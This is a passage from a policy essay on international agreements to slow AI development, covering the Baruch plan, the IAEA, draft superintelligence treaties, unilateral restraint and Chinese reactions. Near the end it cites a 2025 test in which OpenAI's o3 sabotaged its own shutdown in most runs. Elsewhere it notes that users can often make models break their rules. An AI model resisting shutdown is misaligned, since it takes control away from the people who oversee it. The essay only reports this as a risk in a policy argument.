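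The timing of an agreement matters even more for models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly released models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines, so no government could prove that it had deleted them all. If countries paused after building a model that could automate AI research, a cheater could run a hidden copy instead of training a model in secret, and most of the work needed for a breakout might already be done.

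Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop monitoring devices before anyone needs them. Readers can accept this argument without agreeing that a halt is justified, as long as they think governments might want the option later. Its weakness is that nobody knows when the option will disappear, so the same reasoning could support almost any amount of early control.

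China may also not trust a chip-tracking system that the United States first built to keep chips from reaching China. Barnett recommends strengthening American export controls and anti-smuggling efforts as part of the same policy as chip tracking.

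## International bodies with authority over dangerous work

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to decide what happens next. Governments sometimes give part of that job to an international body. How far it can slow a race depends on its powers:

| Power | How it could restrain haste | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Shows each state whether its rivals are keeping the limits | Others have to respond to what inspectors find |
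| License | Dangerous work cannot start without approval | States must accept a refusal from outsiders |
| Own | No state runs the dangerous plants, so none can race with them | A state may seize the plants on its territory |
| Share benefits | A state that holds back still gets useful technology | The shared knowledge may help it cheat |
| Punish | Cheating costs more | Punishing a great power may mean war |

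In 1946 the United States proposed a body with all five.

### The Baruch plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence from the authority. The report is named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who led its panel of advisers. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of its technical ideas.

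The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. Bombs and power stations use much the same material, so if states ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out how each government meant to use the output. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions at once, and its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

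President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch had added a demand that no veto should protect a state from punishment if it broke the rules on atomic energy. Acheson thought this added nothing, since punishing the Soviet Union would mean war whatever the voting rules. He also thought it would make the Soviet Union almost certain to reject the plan.

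The two governments also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. The United States had about nine bombs and would give them up only once the authority was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban under which states would destroy all existing bombs within three months, leaving controls for later. Each government wanted the other to bear the risk that the arrangement would collapse halfway. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

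The UN commission on atomic energy approved the American plan in late December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote shows why Moscow wanted to keep its veto, because without one the United States and its friends could outvote it on almost anything. But a different voting rule would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up in the same week as the vote.

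Rufo Guerreschi heads a coalition that wants President Trump to join China in leading an AI treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so no government would have to give it up first. But the United States has far more compute than China, and the two could easily repeat the 1946 dispute over when the leader must put its advantage under outside control.

### Why the IAEA settled for less

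The Soviet bomb test of 1949 ended any realistic hope of international ownership. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. It inspects its members' plants and helps them use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. Because governments kept ownership of the plants, the agency's inspectors have to police nationally owned facilities, a job the 1946 advisers had considered hopeless.

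The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian technology and a vague promise of disarmament from the five nuclear powers, which did not have to accept the same inspections. According to Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They think help with civilian technology mattered in cases such as Egypt and Ukraine, but acknowledge that alliances also played a part and that some critics blame the same help for spreading weapons technology.

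### Who has to vote for what

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, none with a veto. A simple majority can find that a state has broken its obligations. The board can then withdraw the agency's help, but it has to report the state to the Security Council for anything stronger.

In April 1993 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, although China and Libya voted against. The Council, where China has a veto, asked North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, but first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. China's veto made an early and forceful response unlikely, but it was not the only reason for the delay, since the United States had chosen to negotiate in 1994.

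The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an Executive Council of 41 members. Important decisions usually need the support of two-thirds of the council. But if a member state requests a short-notice "challenge" inspection, which none has ever done, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

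The effect of a demanding voting rule depends on whether dangerous work is allowed by default. Deadlock stops the work if it is illegal until the body approves it, but lets it continue if it is legal until the body objects, and the longer members argue, the less time they have to respond. A body meant to restrain haste should therefore require many votes to approve dangerous work and few to start an inspection.

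Punishment by force is more difficult, because governments can also resort to it too soon. The Security Council veto delays the response to violations, but it has also kept the United Nations from voting to go to war with a nuclear power. The veto cannot stop a state from acting alone. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day without asking the Security Council.

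### Paying a laggard with knowledge

Stafford and Trager ask when a leader could keep a laggard out of a race by sharing some of what it learns. In each period of their model, two states choose whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Any new discovery at the front of the race may be transformative, which ends the race.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on.

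In one example, a period of research costs 1, has a 40% chance of producing a discovery and does an average harm of 0.25 to each state. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, and the two states split that value if both have it. One in ten new discoveries is transformative, which brings the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4. Each state discounts the future by 5% per period. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following values for each choice:

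| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard: hold back / race | Leader: share / withhold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 40.8 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 / −4.7 | 43.9 / 43.1 | The bargain holds |
| 3 | −2.4 / −8.2 | 43.9 / 44.4 | The leader stops sharing |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to hold back, but once it is three behind, its threat to race is too weak for the leader to share. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It does not hold if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a laggard far enough behind stays out anyway, or if they are worth too much, because then no gap makes a bargain possible. Higher stakes for the final prize can make the bargain easier, because a leader that fears losing will share at a larger gap.

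Paying the laggard would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. A leader making yearly payments would stop once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard that took a single payment could keep the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats.

As a plan for AI, the bargain has serious drawbacks. It guarantees that the leader gets the transformative technology, which Beijing is very unlikely to accept, and it rests on a model in which the technology is safe for its owner. Chinese firms also already close much of the gap through distillation, and a laggard that can do this without promising anything has less reason to make a deal.

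Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe four ways to govern military AI, including this kind of bargain. States could stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use, much as they did with nuclear weapons. They could accept verified limits on everyone, or give an international body a monopoly on the most advanced work. Otherwise, one country might come to dominate.

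Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between non-proliferation, verified limits and an international monopoly. Only non-proliferation has a strong precedent. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ABM Treaty comes close, but the United States and the Soviet Union could rely on offensive missiles instead. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits, but states would give up more sovereignty.

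### Two detailed designs for AI

The most detailed recent proposals rely on verified limits, for which there is little precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty. Its four authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario of what governments should do to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

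| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, then other states with large AI programmes or chip industries |
| Limits | A cap on training and a ban on research towards superintelligence | Nearly all chips in inspected data centres, and a ceiling on capability that rises for both countries at once |
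| Who decides | A council of the two powers, by consensus | National regulators, with governments bargaining over disputes |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Each power can destroy the other's newer data centres |
| Road to relaxation | Both powers agree that the danger has passed | A pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, until AI helps to make superintelligence safe |

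The draft would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025 and could do $10^{22}$ calculations in about a week, but they would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$.

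Under the system proposed by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run in writing before it starts, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. If they disagree, the run does not start, which is the right default for dangerous work. But challenge inspections also need the consent of both powers, so each could block inspections of its own sites. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the voting rule is nearly the opposite.

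By contrast, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the project without anyone's consent, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The draft calls for milder measures first unless time is short, which each government judges for itself. A government could therefore find it easier to bomb a suspected data centre than to inspect it. The simplest fix would be to let every requested inspection go ahead unless both powers object. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would limit abuse.

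The draft has better rules for withdrawal than Finke's proposal. A state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would remove the main danger in Finke's proposal, that a leading state could withdraw with its data centres ready to use. It is unclear whether anyone could make the United States or China comply.

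Plan A has no central regulator. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that each country would regulate its own companies, which would publish how they train their models. If the deal broke down, the two powers would destroy the data centres built since it began. One suggestion is that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and that China build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking the other's territory. Destroying the new data centres would address the problem in Gan's model, where chips added during a pause make a later dash faster.

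The plan is also meant to move faster than the draft treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, explains that inspectors could probably find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest might need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Arms agreements also tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms make cheating easier. The plan therefore raises the limit on AI capability as fast as safety allows, then uses a large population of expert-level AIs, confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to control smarter ones, with the option of continuing the pause if they fail.

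The weakest part of the deal is how the United States and China would settle disagreements. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees. Countries in the scenario generally ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The essay asks why either power would let its rival destroy a growing share of its economy without first agreeing on a way to settle disputes.

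One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation, and asked for better ideas. That may be true, but in the 2031 episode the research is legal until the presidents agree to ban it, so the company benefits if they argue for a long time. The draft treaty instead lists approved techniques, so the company would have to wait until both powers agreed to add the new method.

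Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis also gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 6% a year, for a plan that needs roughly a decade. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. The draft treaty also assumes the political change it needs, and acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

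### What governments have accepted so far

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. His successor, who takes office in the new year, will inherit the deadline.

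The United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025, but neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. One is a scientific panel that assesses risks and benefits, and the other is an annual dialogue where governments compare their approaches (dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026)).

Two weeks before Guterres spoke, President Emmanuel Macron of France had gathered governments and companies to launch the Paris Call. The companies that signed promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build ways to shut the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas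 para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

A working off switch would be valuable in an emergency, but the Paris Call gives nobody the authority to order a company to use it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement also set no timetable or penalties. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. Of the five powers a body can hold, the Paris Call offers voluntary inspection and some information sharing.

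### Too powerful, too slow or too weak

A body strong enough to stop superintelligence could also be dangerous. Scher and his co-authors concede that a government could abuse the tracking of chips, training runs and researchers. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. If an unrestrained race would end that way, this is a good reason to prefer their treaty, but the inspectors could still abuse their power.

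Privacy is a particular problem for Plan A, because most AI would run in data centres that governments can monitor. According to the critical essay, the plan limits AI services that keep no record of users' requests to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, a millionth of the 100 billion for services with no such protection. Each power has a strong reason to check that the other is not building a weapon, but little reason to check that the other respects its citizens' privacy. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with far more private use. If so, the cap should be much higher.

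An international body may also fall behind the technology it oversees. The UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change limits immediately in an emergency, but a change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. Formal reviews come only every three years. Better algorithms could make a compute limit much less effective in that time, though the treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this.

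The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers expected a body that only policed others to attract mediocre staff and lose touch with the science, so they wanted their international authority to do the leading research itself. The draft treaty's technical body, by contrast, would test models without building any. An international laboratory would keep its experts current, but it would also do the dangerous work, and a mistake there could be as bad as one anywhere else.

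The remaining objection is that such a body would restrain only states that want to obey. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it to build a bomb. States outside an AI treaty may be easier to stop, because few factories make advanced chips and their owners answer to governments that would probably be members. The two powers in charge would be harder to restrain, because the draft treaty's council could not punish either one without that power's consent. Each would therefore rely on threatening the other, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The treaty would still be an improvement if inspections showed a frightened government what its rival was doing, but a veto over inspections would remove most of that benefit.

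## One-sided restraint that invites a rival to follow

Governments can take years to negotiate an international body, and each may wait for the other to accept limits first. One of them can instead stop some activity on its own, announce this, make the step easy to see, and go further only if its rival responds.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out this method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. A state announces a series of small steps in advance and carries out the first ones on schedule, even if its rival has promised nothing. Each step invites a response without demanding a particular one, and none may weaken the state's ability to retaliate. The state takes larger steps if the rival responds, and resists if the rival takes advantage of them. Osgood expected a suspicious rival to see the first offer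 as a trick, so he wanted the state to keep taking steps for a while even without a response.

Suppose a step costs $c$ if the rival ignores it and brings a benefit $b$ if the rival follows, which happens with probability $\rho$. The step is worthwhile when

$$\rho b > (1-\rho)c, \quad \text{or} \quad \rho > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With $b = 15$ and $c = 1$, a 6.25% chance of a response is enough to justify a step. Suppose the state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is willing to reciprocate, and that a willing rival answers any one step half the time. The first step then has a 15% chance of a response. After one unanswered step, the chance for the next falls to about 9%, and after two, to about 5%. A state looking only one step ahead would therefore take two steps and stop. If $c$ were 5, it would need a 25% chance and would not take even the first step.

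Small steps are affordable, but a state that wanted to deceive its rival could afford them too, so they reveal little about its intentions.

### Four attempts

| | Cost to the first mover | What others could see | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Low for the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests | Large explosions, but not preparations for them | Both sides stopped for almost three years |
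| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low, because the United States relied on nuclear weapons | The American programme closing, but very little of the Soviet one | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme |
| Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low, because many of the weapons had lost their purpose | Weapons leaving foreign bases and ships, but not the destruction of Soviet warheads | Similar Soviet pledges within eight days |
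| US pledge on anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Low, because debris threatens American satellites | Debris from any destructive test | More than 30 states joined, but not Russia, China or India |

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear tests. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own tests and went ahead with them. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and tested twice more in early November, after which all three countries stopped.

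The moratorium rested on public statements, with no inspectors and no duty to give notice. In late August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. It exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, which must have taken long preparation. The United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but was not ready for a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy tried one-sided restraint again in June 1963, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

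President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a Soviet response. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and feared that poorer countries would copy them. The United States destroyed its stocks and turned laboratories over to civilian research. The Soviet Union appeared to follow when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union soon built a much larger programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

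Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans had hidden their own programme rather than ended it. Visible American steps could not fully rule that out, since a laboratory is easy to conceal. The Soviet deception did little harm to American deterrence, because the United States had given up a weapon it did not need. Still, the case clearly shows that a rival can publicly agree to match another country's restraint while secretly refusing to do so.

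In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October. By contrast, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate the START treaty they signed that July. Gorbachev had reason to fear losing control of warheads scattered across a disintegrating country, so Bush's offer may have sped up withdrawals that Moscow wanted anyway. Nobody inspected the withdrawals, and outsiders still do not know how many warheads Russia destroyed.

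The 2022 pledge followed a Russian test in November 2021 that broke up a satellite and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the American position by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it. No country carried out a destructive test in the three years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, since such tests were already rare and China's last one was in 2007.

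In all four cases, the first mover gave up something it hardly needed, so these cases are weak evidence for a pause in AI, where the United States would risk its lead.

### Promising not to dominate

A leader could also promise restraint in how it uses a technology without slowing its development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States might convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The purpose of convincing them is to make a preventive attack less likely.

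In this model, a rival attacks if the chance of being trampled, multiplied by the harm that would do, exceeds the harm of a preventive war. If being trampled would do the rival 100 units of harm and war would do it 40, it attacks when the chance of being trampled is above 40%. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it to trample others. Multiplied together, these give a 51% chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If American assurances lower only the last figure, to 60%, the chance falls to 38% and the rival waits. Modest reassurance can therefore be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is already uncertain.

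Reassuring a rival is much harder if it is sure the advantage is coming. A government that would gain 100 from dominating its rivals will break a promise even if doing so loses it 20 in reputation. Spending 20 in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because the money is gone whatever the government does later. An aggressive government also gains more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, so it would gladly spend the money too.

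Power and time make both problems worse. A state that dominates the world may no longer care what others think of it, and the next president may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several measures:

- **Diplomacy.** Private assurances cost nothing to give, so they prove little. Regular meetings can still show whether American aims are changing and whether a rival believes the promises.
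- **Limits on AI systems.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. Hardware might also prevent some dangerous capabilities, though the technology may need several years of work.
- **Institutional design.** The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could get more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger role in decisions to use force.

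Each of these restraints has a gap. Users can often get models to break their rules, and a rival would have to confirm that every secret system had those rules too. A model that follows its rules might still help invent a weapon that works without the model. One American war powers bill covers combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, so it might not cover a quick attack by machines. Even announcing new controls on AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are close.

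The United States could make a stronger promise by putting something valuable at risk. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This arrangement resembles the exchange of vulnerable data centres in Plan A. Patell and Guest think the US government is very unlikely to accept it today.

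In the race models, a believable promise not to dominate would lower enmity and so reduce the pressure to cut corners. It would not directly reduce the risk of accidents, because the leader could keep developing AI as fast as before.

### How long a leader can pause alone

Gan models a leader that stops while its rival keeps racing. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, as in his model of a joint pause, because it initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader but has less left to learn as the gap closes. It must then rely on its own slower research.

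If the follower's own research speed is constant, the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and $u$ is the ratio of that progress to the progress from its own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that $u$ is about 3.9 and $\delta$ about 13%. With these values, the lead would shrink fastest in the early months of a pause. Measured at the leader's earlier pace, it would shrink by about two and a half months during a three-month pause and by about four during a six-month pause.

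Some domestic limits backfire when the rival races. Gan compares several, and the results depend on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists, for example because that country can then protect itself from the other's project:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the danger then ends | If the follower carries on to the same level |
|---|---|---|
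| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

With no rival, the risk cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models, which resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period, would lower it to 68%. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable. A racing follower then has time to catch up, and both countries run highly dangerous systems at once.

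A much stricter limit fails differently, because it lets the follower overtake the leader. With the 0.06% research share that suited Gan's three laboratories when they had no foreign rival, this would happen after about 13.6 months. The leader needs a research share of at least about 0.85% to stay ahead.

Better security can give the leader more time to pause. If it halved the speed at which the follower learns from the leader, the leader could pause for 15.2 months without losing its lead. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 18%, assuming the danger ends with the first arrival. China would probably see tighter security as another attempt to hold it back.

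These are scenario figures, and their most important assumption is that the follower races no matter what the leader does. They measure the downside of the leader's restraint when the follower does not reciprocate, and cannot show how likely it is to reciprocate.

### Whether China would follow

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the American objection bluntly in a remark quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he said at an event on 8 September that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and suggests that he was partly addressing Americans who oppose data centres near their homes.

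The best reply to Bessent is that nobody has tested his prediction, because the US government has never offered to pause. Under Gan's assumptions, a leader six months ahead could stop for three months, watch what China did and restart while still in front. Bessent's argument is stronger against a long pause, or if even a brief Chinese lead would be ruinous.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China wants limits because it is behind, and that it would cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Inspectors could not expose the cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a cyberattack. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and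 the Soviet record on arms control. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, would be another example.

Their criticism concerns treaties, and a temporary one-sided pause avoids part of the problem because the United States could end it without breaking any agreement. But the United States would still have to know whether China had paused too. The best solution is to ask China for a response that outsiders can see, such as stopping construction of large data centres, and to treat unverifiable promises as no response. This would leave secret research unchecked, so it could justify only a short pause unless the two countries then agreed on inspections.

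Dodge and Hochberg recommend going as fast as possible while denying China chips. But they cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs that included no explicit instruction to allow it. If systems like that are dangerous, it is unsafe for the United States to rush even if China refuses to slow down.

Beijing's statements on slowing AI development are less uniform than the headlines suggest. Xinhua's brief report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), says that on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. It contains no explicit refusal to slow down. РБК-Україна's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ* gives a more direct version, which it attributes to NBC News, that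 nobody can stop AI's development and that states should cooperate on its risks instead of holding it back.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (quoted in The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Beijing regards AI as central to its sovereignty and sees calls for a pause as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The Global Times called Amodei's September essay, which backs export controls, a "Cold War playbook" (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

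Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, offers the best reply to this rejection. He sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, which also notes that China's latest AI safety framework covers autonomous agents and the possibility that AI will improve itself. At the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen put development first, another senior adviser, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace but also called for mandatory incident reporting, according to Free Press Journal. Beijing may therefore object more to the American terms than to limits themselves. An American step that asked for nothing in advance would be harder to describe as containment, though Beijing might still suspect a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have.

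The closest thing to such a step so far has come from companies. According to Free Press Journal, Amodei and Altman both say their companies slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman says this was a real competitive disadvantage. Chinese executives have generally not called for slowing down, according to Mint. But this was a poor test of whether they would reciprocate, because outsiders could see little of the American slowdown and neither company had the authority to offer China anything for following.
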